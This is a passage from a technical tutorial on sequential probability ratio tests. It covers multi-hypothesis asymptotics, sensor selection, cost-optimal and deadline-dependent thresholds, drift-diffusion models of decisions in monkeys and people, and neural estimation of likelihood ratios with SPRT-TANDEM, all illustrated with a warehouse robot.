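Some alternatives take more observations to rule out than others. *A Numerical Approach to Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing for Bernoulli Model* compares exact results for the matrix SPRT with approximate formulas, using three possible success rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. If the true rate is 30%, each observation adds an average of 0.082 to the log-likelihood ratio against 50%, but only 0.022 to the ratio against 40%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 therefore takes about 36 observations against 50% and 139 against 40%. By the time the test has ruled out 40%, it has almost always ruled out 50% as well.

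When the permitted error rate is small, the mean length of the test when hypothesis i is true is therefore

mean number ≈ log(1/error rate) / divergence from i to its nearest rival.

The nearest rival is the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from i, so evidence against it builds up most slowly. In the limit, no accurate test can have a shorter mean run than is needed to tell the true hypothesis from this rival, since every accurate test must at least do that. Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (1999), in *Multihypothesis sequential probability ratio tests*, proved that the posterior rule and a version of the pairwise rule both reach this minimum in the limit. Their result covers the mean of the run length, of its square and of every higher power, so the two rules also avoid unnecessarily long runs, at least in the limit.

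For clear aisles, the error rate in the formula is how often the robot reports "clear" when the aisle is not clear. The robot could finish quickly in clear aisles by accepting "clear" on little evidence, and the resulting mistakes would all occur in the other aisles. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli construct a test of this kind to show that the formula fails if it uses the error rate in clear aisles instead. They describe the best possible performance by that measure as an unsolved problem.

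If the permitted error rates differ, the slowest comparison may not involve the nearest rival. The robot's sensor separates all three hypotheses equally well, and each reading adds 0.44 on average to the evidence against each false one. In a clear aisle, the robot needs about seven readings to reduce the chance that it has missed a crate to one in twenty, and about sixteen to reduce the chance that it has missed a person to one in a thousand. Tartakovsky's formula divides the required evidence by the divergence for each rival and takes the largest result.

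### Why these tests are only nearly optimal

The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem doesn't carry over to three hypotheses. In its proof, the robot continues while its posterior is in an interval, whose ends become the two thresholds. With three hypotheses, the posterior is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hypothesis. The same argument gives a region around each corner where the robot should stop, but the edge of each region is usually a curve, because the value of the next reading depends on how the remaining doubt is divided among the rival hypotheses as well as on how much doubt there is. The posterior rule replaces each curve with one straight line, and the pairwise rule replaces it with two straight lines.

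Wang and Mei write that nobody has a tractable formula for the optimal test with three or more hypotheses. A computer can still approximate the curves in small problems. *Optimal Sequential Multi-class Diagnosis* measures how much worse the posterior rule performs in simulations than a computed optimal policy, and concludes that fixed thresholds can't fully capture the sequential nature of the problem.

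The limiting formula can also be inaccurate at ordinary error rates. Suppose the robot knows in advance that the aisle isn't clear and only has to tell a crate from a person. With a lead of three, it takes 7.0 readings on average and is wrong 3.6% of the time. Adding "clear" to the list raises these figures to 8.1 readings and 5.4%. According to the formula, the time shouldn't change, because the third hypothesis is no nearer than the second. But the robot now has to wait for whichever of its two leads grows more slowly, and chance variation in the readings can delay either.

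Like Lai's theorem for two hypotheses, the formula concerns only the ratio between the test's mean length and the shortest possible one. Lorden found a stronger result in 1977. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that the difference between the two lengths also shrinks to zero as the permitted error rates do, if the designer adjusts the thresholds of the matrix SPRT for the expected overshoot. Lorden's proof requires independent readings and a finite mean square for the evidence in a single reading.

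### Dependent readings

As with Wald's test, the pairwise error bounds still hold when the observations are dependent, provided the likelihood ratio is correct, but guaranteeing a fast decision requires a further assumption about how steadily the evidence builds up.

Tartakovsky divides the evidence for the true hypothesis over each rival by the number of readings n, and requires this average to settle down to a positive constant, I. (He also allows some other rates of growth, such as evidence that grows with the square root of n.) It isn't enough for the average to settle down eventually. For every margin of error, however small, the chance that the average after n readings is off by more than the margin must shrink so fast that the sum of these chances over all n is finite:

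P(off after 1 reading) + P(off after 2 readings) + P(off after 3 readings) + … < ∞.

Under this condition, called complete convergence, the matrix SPRT has the shortest possible mean length in the limit, with I in place of the divergence. Tartakovsky weights the n-th term by n to the power r − 1 to cover the mean of the r-th power of the length. His result requires less than quick convergence, the condition that Lai used for two hypotheses in 1981 and Tartakovsky used for several in 1998.

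The robot's mean waiting time can be infinite even when its average evidence per reading is certain to converge to its normal value. Suppose the robot starts with fog on its lens that always clears eventually, but has a 1-in-n chance of lasting more than n readings. Readings are normal once the fog clears, so the average still converges. But the fog's mean duration is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, and so the robot's mean waiting time is infinite too. The condition rules this case out because the chance that the average is still far from its normal value after n readings shrinks only about as fast as 1/n.

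### Choosing what to observe next

Many agents can also choose their observations. A robot can point its camera somewhere else, and a doctor can order a different test. Herman Chernoff studied this problem for two hypotheses in 1959 under the name "sequential design of experiments", and Bessler extended his work to more than two in 1960. The problem is now also called controlled sensing.

Suppose the robot has two sensors and uses one at a time. A thermal camera reports warm or cold, and a sonar reports an echo or silence. A person is warm and returns an echo, a crate is cold and returns an echo, and a clear aisle is cold and silent. Each report is right 80% of the time. When one of two hypotheses is true, a reading adds an average of 0.83 to the evidence for it over the other if they predict different reports from that sensor, and nothing if they predict the same report.

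Nitinawarat and Veeravalli describe a selection rule that works as follows.

1. Find the hypothesis that has the highest likelihood so far.
2. Assume for the moment that this best guess is true. Choose the sensor, or the random mixture of sensors, for which evidence against the nearest rival grows fastest.
3. At certain steps fixed in advance, ignore the best guess and pick a sensor at random.
4. Take the reading and update the likelihoods. Stop if the best guess beats every rival by the required ratio, and otherwise return to step 1.

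| Best guess | Thermal camera can rule out | Sonar can rule out | Choice | Evidence per reading against the nearest rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Crate, clear | Clear | Always thermal | 0.83 |
| Clear | Person | Crate, person | Always sonar | 0.83 |
| Crate | Person | Clear | Each half the time | 0.42 |

When a crate is the leading hypothesis, the robot needs both sensors, because the thermal camera can't rule out a clear aisle and the sonar can't rule out a person. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 therefore takes roughly seven readings for a crate, compared with four for a clear aisle or a person.

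The random readings in step 3 protect against a wrong early guess. They must be frequent enough for the best guess to become correct quickly, but rare enough to make up only a small share of a long run. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli space them increasingly far apart, at steps given by the powers of a fixed number, rounded up. With powers of 1.5, the robot would explore at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18, 26 and so on. They prove that in the limit of small error rates, this robot is as fast as one that knew the true hypothesis from the start and only needed to prove it. Their rule also covers sensors that use different amounts of a resource, such as a camera that drains the battery, by maximizing evidence per unit of the resource instead of per reading.

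Wang and Mei use a simpler version with only two stages. In their setting, a sensor can send only a short message, such as a single bit, to the computer that makes the decision, so the system must choose how to compress each reading. It uses any reasonable compression scheme to make a preliminary guess, then switches once to the scheme that best tests that guess. If the final posterior must reach 99.9%, one of their suggested settings makes the preliminary guess when the posterior reaches about 86%. The second stage keeps the evidence from the first, but the final decision can differ from the guess.

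Changing what an agent observes can be slow, as when a robot has to drive to another viewpoint. Prabhu, Bhashyam and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Multi-hypothesis Testing in Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, add a cost for every switch between sources of observations. After each reading, their agent tosses a biased coin to decide whether to stay with the current source or choose again, so it switches less often. They prove that this doesn't change the rate at which total cost grows as the permitted error rate falls, but their simulations show an extra delay. This delay doesn't grow with the required evidence, so it drops out of the limiting theory, but it would still noticeably slow a robot with a modest error target.

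### When the truth is not on the list

Every guarantee so far assumes that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The robot may well meet something its designer didn't think of, and it can't detect this from the posteriors alone. The softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so a hypothesis that explains the readings badly can still approach a posterior of one if the others explain them worse.

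Suppose a forklift is moving down the aisle toward the robot, and the sensor labels it "crate" 50% of the time, "person" 40% and "clear" 10%. On average, each reading adds 0.11 to the evidence for a crate over a person and 0.44 to the evidence for a crate over a clear aisle. If the robot kept taking readings, its posterior for a crate would approach one, and it would be nearly certain that it could safely drive around the moving forklift.

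Even if the lens is so dirty that all three labels come up equally often, one score will still get far enough ahead by chance to stop the test, as happened with the plastic strip. The posterior rule at 95% then takes about 19 readings on average and picks a label at random, but still reports 95% confidence.

The designer can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", but it needs a likelihood like any other. It might predict all three labels equally often and have the same prior as the rest. This helps with the dirty lens, because the catch-all then describes the readings exactly. It doesn't help with the forklift, because "crate" still fits the forklift's readings slightly better than the catch-all does, so the posterior probability of "crate" still approaches one.

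The catch-all also slows down ordinary decisions. After four readings of "crate" and one of "person", the posterior for a crate is 0.83 with the catch-all, compared with 0.95 without it. When there is a crate, each reading adds an average of only 0.15 to the evidence for a crate over "something else", compared with 0.44 over "person". The catch-all is now the hardest alternative to rule out, so at very high evidence thresholds the robot takes about three times as long to decide.

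The designer can also broaden each hypothesis, so that "crate" covers a range of label frequencies. Tartakovsky extends the matrix SPRT to such ranges. In one version of the test, the robot decides whether to reject "crate" by comparing the likelihood of the readings averaged over all the possibilities with their likelihood under the label frequency in the "crate" range that fits them best. This keeps the error rate within its bound for every label frequency in that range. The designer can also leave an indifference zone between the ranges, where any verdict is acceptable. The error bound still doesn't cover a forklift that falls outside every range or inside the indifference zone.

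A third option is to let the robot reject the whole list. Before acting, it checks whether its readings are plausible under the winning hypothesis, and hands over to an operator if they are not. In a hundred readings, a forklift might be labelled "crate" fifty times, "person" forty times and "clear" ten times. A real crate would produce counts this far from its expected 60, 20 and 20 about twice in a million trials, by the standard chi-square approximation. But after ten readings the counts might be five, four and one, which would be unremarkable for a crate. Detecting the mismatch can take far more readings than reaching the threshold, so the robot will often have driven off before the mismatch is detectable.

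## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and delay

So far the designer has chosen acceptable error rates and worked out the thresholds from them, but without a reason why the robot should be wrong 5% of the time rather than 1%. A designer who can quantify how bad errors and delay are doesn't have to pick an error rate, because those values determine which threshold gives the lowest total expected loss.

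### The price of a threshold

If every reading costs the same,

total cost = cost of an error × probability of an error + cost of a reading × mean number of readings.

Suppose the robot has the sensor that is right 70% of the time, half of all aisles contain an obstacle, and both kinds of error cost the same. With a lead of four, the robot is wrong 3.3% of the time and takes 9.3 readings on average. If an error costs 100 and a reading costs 1, the average cost is 3.3 for errors plus 9.3 for readings, or 12.6 in total. The table gives the totals for other leads and costs.

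| Lead required | Error rate | Mean readings | Total cost: error 100, reading 1 | Total cost: error 1,000, reading 1 | Total cost: error 100, reading 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (toss a coin) | 50% | 0 | 50.0 | 500.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 31.0 | 301.0 | **40.0** |
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 19.0 | 158.6 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 13.7 | 79.4 | 71.4 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | **12.6** | 42.0 | 96.7 |
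| 5 | 1.4% | 12.1 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 122.9 |
| 6 | 0.62% | 14.8 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 148.8 |
| 7 | 0.26% | 17.4 | 17.7 | **20.1** | 174.3 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 20.0 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 199.7 |

If the cost of an error rises tenfold, the best lead rises from four to seven. The robot takes 17.4 readings instead of 9.3, and the total cost rises by only 60%. If the cost of a reading rises tenfold instead, the best lead drops to one. The robot then acts on its first reading and is wrong in 30% of aisles, and the total cost is still more than three times the original. Keeping the lead at four would raise the total cost to 96.7, almost twice that of tossing a coin without taking any readings.

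A short formula explains the pattern. If the robot stops when the evidence reaches a high threshold a, its error rate is about e^−a and it takes about a/divergence readings. Raising the threshold slightly reduces the cost of errors and increases the cost of readings. The two changes cancel when

a ≈ log(cost of an error × divergence / cost of a reading).

This sensor's divergence is 0.339 per reading. If an error costs 100 times as much as a reading, the formula gives a threshold of 3.5, or a lead of 4.2. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold is 5.8, or a lead of 6.9. The threshold depends on the logarithm of this cost ratio, so multiplying the ratio by ten always adds about 2.3. At the best threshold, errors add about three readings' worth of expected cost, however high the ratio is, and the rest of the total cost comes from waiting.

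Designers rarely know these costs exactly. If an error costs 1,000 but the designer assumes 100, the robot stops at a lead of four, which raises its total cost from 20.1 to 42.0. Assuming 1,000 when an error costs 100 raises the total only from 12.6 to 17.7. Overestimating the cost of errors is therefore safer than underestimating it, provided the designer is right that readings have a low cost.

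The two kinds of error usually have different costs. If a collision costs 1,000, a needless halt 100 and a reading 1, the rule with the lowest total cost, 16.2, requires a lead of seven greens to drive on and four reds to report an obstacle. Here each threshold is the same as the one in the table for the cost of the error it guards against. The prior shifts both leads, as it did for the posterior cut-off. If only one aisle in ten has an obstacle, the prior is equivalent to about 2.6 green readings.

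### When another reading is worth its price

The table compares rules that fix a lead in advance. Under an optimal-stopping rule, the robot instead compares, after every reading, the expected cost of stopping now with the cost of one more reading plus the expected cost of acting optimally afterwards. It should continue only while the second is lower. Wald and Wolfowitz made this comparison too, but used the costs only as a device in their proof. In 1949 Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick applied the same reasoning to sequential decisions more generally.

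With an error cost of 100 and a reading cost of 1, stopping at a lead of three costs 7.3 and continuing costs 6.2. At a lead of four, stopping costs 3.3 and continuing costs 3.9. The robot should therefore stop at a lead of four, which matches the table.

This comparison must account for more than the next reading. Suppose the robot has one more red than green. Another reading will take the lead to two, where the robot would still report an obstacle, or to zero, where either verdict is equally good. That reading can't improve the decision by itself, so a robot that considers only the next reading always stops at a lead of one and incurs a loss of 31.0 instead of 12.6.

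Two more readings are worth taking. There is a 21% chance that both will be green, in which case the robot would change its verdict and reduce its chance of error from 70% to 30%. This saves 8.4 on average, while the two readings cost 2. The first reading is valuable partly because it lets the robot decide whether to take the second.

In *Early Classification of Time Series Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020) study programs that must classify a series of measurements before it is complete. They call a rule myopic if it uses only the information available now, and non-myopic if it also predicts future costs. Their non-myopic methods use complete past series to estimate what later measurements are likely to add, and they did better than a strong myopic method in a wide variety of conditions.

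### When waiting does harm

A sensor reading uses little electricity, so almost all of its cost comes from what can happen while the robot waits. If the robot is blocking a busy corridor and each reading brings a 1% chance of an accident that costs 1,000, each reading adds an expected cost of 10. These are roughly the costs in the last column of the table, where the robot should act on its first reading. A designer who counted only the sensor's electricity would set a much higher threshold.

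Harm can also grow with time. Achenchabe and colleagues give the example of an emergency ward that must decide whether a patient needs a risky operation. Waiting usually makes the patient's condition clearer but leaves the staff less time to prepare. In their formula, the total cost is the expected cost of a wrong classification plus a delay cost, which can be any function that never decreases over time. Both must be in the same unit, such as dollars, so someone has to decide how bad an hour of a patient's deterioration is compared with an unnecessary operation.

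A constant threshold is no longer best if the cost of waiting rises. Suppose each reading costs 1 until a forklift arrives behind the robot, and 10 after that. Once the forklift arrives, the robot should stop at a lead of one. If the robot knows the arrival time in advance, it should start lowering its threshold beforehand. When only one reading at cost 1 remains, it needs a lead of two instead of four, because following up a doubtful result from that reading would cost 10.

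The harm from delay may also depend on which hypothesis is true. If the robot is looking for an injured person, waiting does little harm in an empty aisle but a great deal where somebody is bleeding. The expected harm of taking another reading therefore rises with the robot's estimate of the probability that someone is injured, so it should call for help at a lower threshold than if delay were equally harmful in every aisle.

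### Deadlines

A deadline also makes the best threshold fall over time, because after each step the robot has fewer readings left and less chance to correct a mistake. The best threshold stays constant without a deadline, since the robot faces the same future whenever it has the same lead.

To find the best rule, the designer starts at the deadline and works backwards, a method known as backward induction. Yu (2026), in *CC-AOS*, writes the calculation as

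V_0(s) = g(s), and V_h(s) = min{ g(s), λ + C_h(s) } when h is at least 1.

Here s is the robot's current information state, h is the number of readings left, g(s) is the expected cost of stopping now, and λ is the cost of one reading. V_h(s) is the lowest expected cost from this point on. C_h(s) is the average of V_(h−1) over the states the next reading could produce.

With an error cost of 100 and a reading cost of 1, the calculation for the robot begins as follows.

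1. With no readings left, the robot must answer. Its expected cost is 50 if the colors are tied, 30 at a lead of one, 15.5 at a lead of two and 7.3 at a lead of three.
2. With one reading left and a tie, another reading brings the cost down to 1 + 30 = 31, so the robot should take it. At a lead of one, the last reading can't improve the verdict, so the robot should stop.
3. With two readings left and a lead of one, the next reading has a 58% chance of giving a lead of two and a 42% chance of giving a tie. Continuing costs 1 + 0.58 × 15.5 + 0.42 × 31 = 23.0. Stopping costs 30, so the robot should continue. At a lead of two it should stop.

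Repeating the last step for larger numbers of readings gives the full rule.

| Readings left | Lead at which to stop |
| --- | --- |
| 8 or more | 4 |
| 3 to 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Any, with a coin toss if tied |

If the deadline comes after ten readings, this rule has an expected cost of 16.3. The expected cost is 17.3 for a robot that requires a lead of four until the deadline and then takes a majority vote, and 16.6 for one that requires a lead of three throughout, only 2% more than the best rule. Without the deadline, the robot's expected cost would be 12.6, so most of the extra cost comes from the deadline. Yu had a similar result with recordings of engine noise, where tuned constant thresholds did as well on average as a learned rule that took the remaining time into account.

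The threshold stays constant if the deadline has the same chance of arriving after every reading. The robot then learns nothing about how much time is left by reaching another reading, so it faces the same problem again. Such a deadline makes waiting riskier, which lowers the threshold by the same amount at every reading.

A falling threshold can be dangerous if it permits the riskier action on weak evidence. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models drivers deciding whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. The thresholds for going and for staying depend on how many seconds away the car is. Both are at full height when the car is far off, fall to half that height at an intermediate time, and approach zero when the car is very close. The model describes how people behave, and a robot that copied it might pull out on very little evidence just when the gap was smallest.

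Assigning a separate loss to each error avoids this. Suppose again that the loss is 1,000 for a collision and 100 for a needless halt. If the robot must decide now, driving on has the lower expected loss only when the probability of an obstacle is below 1/11, or 9.1%. That probability is 15.5% when green leads by two and 7.3% when it leads by three. The lead required for driving on therefore falls from seven to three as the deadline approaches, but no lower. At the deadline, the robot halts unless green leads by at least three.

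### When the robot doesn't know how hard the case is

The constant threshold also relied on knowing how reliable the sensor is. Suppose that on half of all runs a smear makes red and green readings equally likely, whatever is in the aisle. On the other runs the sensor is right 70% of the time. The robot can tell which kind of run it is in only from the readings.

| Readings taken to reach a lead of four | Chance that the lens is smeared | Chance that the verdict is wrong |
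| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33% | 19% |
| 10 | 46% | 25% |
| 20 | 67% | 35% |
| 30 | 83% | 42% |

If the robot knows its sensor is clean, a lead of four means a 3.3% chance of error, however long it took to reach. If the robot doesn't know this, the same lead is weaker evidence the longer it took, because a clean sensor would probably have produced it sooner. Future readings are also less likely to be informative. After fifty evenly split readings, the chance that the lens is clean is only 1.3%. Even if the robot were certain to learn the truth whenever the lens was clean, this would reduce its average loss by only 0.6, which is less than the loss from taking one more reading. The robot should therefore stop and toss a coin, whereas a robot that knew its sensor was clean would keep taking readings until it had a lead of four.

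*Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) gives the same explanation for why thresholds should fall when easy and hard cases are mixed.

### The drift-diffusion model

Kira and colleagues use a continuous version of Wald's test called the drift-diffusion model, which is widely used in psychology and neuroscience. If a sensor reports thousands of times a second, and each report is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a graph of the lead looks like a jagged line that drifts towards the correct answer. In a short time Δt, the lead x changes by μΔt on average, with a variance of σ²Δt. The test ends with a decision when x reaches B or −B.

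If the drift is equally strong in either direction, the evidence is 2μx/σ². There is no overshoot, so the formulas are exact:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2μB/σ²)), and mean decision time = (B/μ) × (1 − 2 × error rate).

These are the continuous counterparts of the robot's error rate and mean number of readings. To predict a person's reaction time, researchers add a delay for seeing the stimulus and making the response.

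*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) analyzes six models of two-choice decisions and finds that all but one can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model. The drift-diffusion model predicts that most reaction times will be fairly short but a few will be very long, a pattern that is common in humans and also appears in the robot's runs.

Laboratory subjects usually make many decisions in a row, and researchers often assume that they try to earn as much as possible per minute. Under this assumption, researchers don't have to assign a separate value to time, because a subject who deliberates for another second loses what they could have earned in that second. Bogacz and colleagues prove that a single threshold maximizes this reward rate.

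The best threshold depends on how long the robot has to wait between decisions. Suppose it earns one point for each correct verdict, takes ten readings a second and pauses for two seconds between aisles. Stopping at a lead of two earns 21.6 points a minute, and stopping at a lead of four earns 19.8. If the pause is ten seconds, the lead of four is better, with 5.3 points a minute against 4.9. The robot earns less per minute when the pauses are long, so it loses fewer points by spending a little longer on each verdict.

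### Thresholds in monkeys and people

*A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Kira, Yang and Shadlen, 2015) describes an experiment, designed to resemble Wald's test, in which two trained monkeys chose between two targets, one of which would bring a reward. A monkey could choose at any time by moving its eyes to a target, and until it did, a new shape appeared every quarter of a second. Each of the eight shapes had its own log-likelihood ratio, and four shapes favored each target.

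One monkey used 5.7 shapes on average and got 85% of its choices right, while the other used 2.4 and got 80% right. Using only one shape, a monkey could have got at most 63% right. The average evidence at the moment of choice was about the same whether the monkey had used few shapes or many, as one would expect if it stopped at a threshold. If the monkeys had decided when to stop without regard to the evidence, the average would have grown with the number of shapes.

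The researchers also recorded from 67 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the brain involved in eye movements. The neurons' firing rates rose and fell with the evidence for a target. Just before the monkey chose that target, the rates converged on about 50 spikes a second. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* reports similar tracking of evidence in 207 neurons from two monkeys. But temporarily inactivating the area on one side of the brain had almost no effect on choices in a related task, so these neurons may reflect a decision that other parts of the brain can make without them.

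The monkeys earned rewards at 86% and 92% of the maximum possible rate. Kira and colleagues doubt that the monkeys were trying to maximize that rate, because monkeys seem averse to deliberation itself. In the slower monkey, firing rates also rose over time when the evidence was neutral, which researchers call an urgency signal. Adding the same amount to the running totals for both targets has the same effect as lowering both thresholds by that amount.

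Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, found that monkeys may speed up their decisions by starting closer to the threshold. They recorded from LIP neurons while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots under a fast and a slow regime. The neurons fired at a similar rate at the moment of decision in both regimes. But under the fast regime they were more active from the start regardless of the evidence, so they needed less evidence to reach that rate.

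To find out how people respond to a change in the cost of time, Kira and colleagues (2025) had four people judge whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. The fraction of dots moving together varied from none to about half. Participants gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and were told to earn points as fast as they could. After ten sessions, the researchers secretly added deadlines to half of the trials. If participants missed a deadline, the trial ended and their score didn't change, just as when they blinked.

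At the participants' original speed, the deadlines would have canceled about 10% of trials. The participants sped up, so the deadlines canceled fewer than 5%. Their reaction times fell by 34% when there was no overall motion, but by only 9% when the motion was strongest. They saved most of their time on trials where further deliberation would have gained them little. Three of the four participants were 15–40% faster in the first session with deadlines, after only 9 to 12 cancellations.

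The researchers estimated each participant's thresholds from their choices and reaction times. All four participants' thresholds fell during a trial and were lower after the deadlines began. The researchers calculated the optimal thresholds by backward induction, subtracting the participant's own earning rate for each unit of time spent. That rate depends on the thresholds, so they tried different rates until the assumed rate matched the one the thresholds produced. The participants earned 99% of the maximum on average, both with and without deadlines. Three of the four would have earned less after the deadlines began if they had kept their original thresholds.

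### Do thresholds really fall?

Researchers disagree about how often people and animals lower their thresholds during a decision. *Of monkeys and men* sets out three models. In the standard model, the thresholds stay constant. In the second, they move inward, and in the third, an urgency signal that grows with time multiplies the evidence. The last two make such similar predictions that they are hard to tell apart using behavioral data.

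One test of whether thresholds are constant is to compare slow and fast decisions at the same stimulus strength. If thresholds are constant, slow decisions should be no less accurate than fast ones, as with the robot's clean sensor. In the dots experiment, slower decisions were less accurate at a given motion strength, and the difference was larger after the deadlines began.

Slow decisions could also be less accurate because a participant's attention varies from trial to trial. The evidence would then be weaker on some trials than on others, even with the same motion on the screen. Slow decisions would include more of the weak trials, which would lower their accuracy even if the thresholds were constant. The method used to estimate the thresholds allows them to have any shape, but assumes that evidence arrives at the same average rate on every trial of equal strength. *Misspecified models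 create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* warns about this kind of error, in which a wrong assumption in a model makes people seem to adjust their strategy when they don't.

Noise can also hide a threshold or make it appear to rise. In the shapes experiment, the faster monkey had slightly more evidence, on average, on trials where it used more shapes. Kira and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which the threshold was constant but the brain's record of each shape was noisy. If the brain registers the early shapes too weakly, the monkey needs another shape, which adds to the total that the researchers calculate.

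Other researchers question whether people accumulate evidence at all. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* describes the urgency-gating model, in which old evidence fades with a time constant of less than 250 milliseconds, so the urgency signal multiplies mostly recent evidence. Such rapid forgetting is hard to reconcile with the shapes experiment, in which shapes still influenced one monkey's choice 1.5 seconds later and the other's 0.75 seconds later.

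With more than two options, the best stopping regions have curved edges, as they did for the robot's three hypotheses. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* shows that curved boundaries can produce part of what looks like an urgency signal even if they never move, because the evidence needed for one option changes as the remaining doubt shifts among the others.

A similar problem arises in models of learning. In *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*, Miletić, Boag and colleagues (2021) studied 55 people who learned by trial and error which symbols were more likely to earn points. With practice, their responses sped up more than the standard diffusion model predicted. Earlier researchers had suggested adding a threshold that falls with time. Miletić and colleagues instead explained the speed-up with constant thresholds and a separate accumulator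 for each option. Each accumulator gathers evidence faster as the person comes to expect more reward from the options overall.

O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, argue that brain recordings can help to choose between models that predict the same behavior. The urgency signals in monkeys are evidence of this kind. The deadline experiment is good evidence that people demand less evidence when the cost of time rises, because the researchers changed that cost and the same four people responded. It is weaker evidence about the exact shape of their thresholds, which differed from person to person. Earning 99% of the maximum doesn't establish the shape either, since quite different thresholds can earn nearly the same amount, as in the robot's ten-reading example.

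## Learning the likelihood ratio from data

So far, the robot's sensors have produced simple labels, and the designer knew how often each label was right. A camera produces images. To run Wald's test on them, the designer would need the probability of every possible image in a clear aisle and in an obstructed one, and nobody can write those probabilities down. Consecutive images are also nearly identical, so the robot can't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to estimate the likelihood ratio from recorded examples.

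### From a classifier's score to a likelihood ratio

Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of x = [P(obstacle | x) / P(clear | x)] ÷ [P(obstacle) / P(clear)].

A classifier trained on labelled images estimates the posterior odds that an image shows an obstacle. Dividing these by the prior odds, which are the ratio of obstructed to clear images in the training set, gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose 90% of the training images show clear aisles, and the classifier gives a new image a 50% chance of showing an obstacle. The posterior odds are 1 to 1 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the image is nine times as probable with an obstacle as without one. A designer who forgot to divide would treat this image as neutral and repeat the error with every further image.

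The classifier only has to learn what distinguishes the two kinds of aisle, so it can ignore the color of the floor, which a full model of the images would have to describe. Statisticians call this approach density ratio estimation. *Wald-Kernel* (2015), an early attempt to use it for sequential testing, learns a log-likelihood ratio function from samples, then runs an ordinary SPRT with it. The training objective favors functions that let the test stop early.

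### Frames that share information

Suppose three video frames each have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of an obstacle. The ratio for all three is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 if the frames are independent, but still 4 if they are copies of one another. Scores for single frames can't distinguish these cases, so the classifier also has to evaluate frames together.

Ebihara and colleagues (2020), who work at the Japanese electronics company NEC, built this into a method called SPRT-TANDEM. They assume that, within each class, a frame depends only on the N frames before it. With N = 1, the formula for three frames is

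log ratio(1, 2, 3) = log ratio(1, 2) + log ratio(2, 3) − log ratio(2).

Both pairs contain frame 2, so the formula subtracts that frame's evidence once. For longer videos, it adds the evidence from every pair of neighboring frames and subtracts the evidence from each frame that two pairs share. For larger N, it adds the evidence from overlapping windows of N + 1 frames and subtracts the evidence from the N frames that neighboring windows share.

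| Relation between the three frames | Ratio for one frame | Ratio for a pair | Formula with N = 1 | Multiplying single frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies | 4 | 4 | 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 | 64 |
| Partly overlapping | 4 | 8 | 8 × 8 / 4 = 16 | 64 |
| Independent | 4 | 16 | 16 × 16 / 4 = 64 | 64 |

The formula is exact only if N is large enough. For example, if a flickering lamp makes every third frame identical, a robot that uses N = 1 will count the repeated frames as new evidence. But Ebihara and colleagues warn that a large N can bring in uninformative frames, which make decisions late or wrong, and that networks are harder to train over long time spans.

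### SPRT-TANDEM and digits hidden in noise

In SPRT-TANDEM, one network turns each frame into a short list of numbers, and a second processes these lists sequentially and estimates the posterior for each window. The formula then combines the estimates into the log-likelihood ratio for Wald's test.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. One is the cross-entropy of the window estimates, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The other applies to the combined log-likelihood ratio. It converts the ratio to a probability, assuming equal priors, and measures how far that is from the correct answer of 0 or 1:

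loss = average of |y − σ(estimated log-likelihood ratio)|, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

This second loss can reward exaggeration. Suppose 80% of sequences that look a certain way contain an obstacle. Reporting 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while reporting 1 gives only 0.2. Cross-entropy pulls the estimate back towards 0.8, but the sum of the two losses would be lowest at about 0.87 if the network could set this estimate freely. The estimated log-likelihood ratio would then be 36% too high. Ebihara and colleagues argue that their loss brings the estimate close to the true ratio, and report that it reduced estimation errors in a simulation with normally distributed data. But *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, acknowledges that nobody has proved that the estimate converges to the true ratio.

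The main experiment used Nosaic MNIST, a dataset the researchers made, with 50,000 training videos and 10,000 test videos. Each video has 20 frames and shows a handwritten digit that is obscured by noise at first and gradually becomes clear. The program must decide whether the digit is odd or even. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on odd and even digits.

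| Method | Mean of 2 frames | Mean of 5 frames | Mean of 10 frames | Mean of 19 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPRT-TANDEM, N = 0 | 92.43% | 99.20% | 99.50% | 99.50% |
| SPRT-TANDEM, N = 10 | 93.77% | 99.37% | 99.51% | 99.51% |
| LSTM-m | 88.74% | 97.62% | 99.19% | 99.48% |
| LSTM-s | 89.01% | 97.91% | 99.28% | 99.52% |

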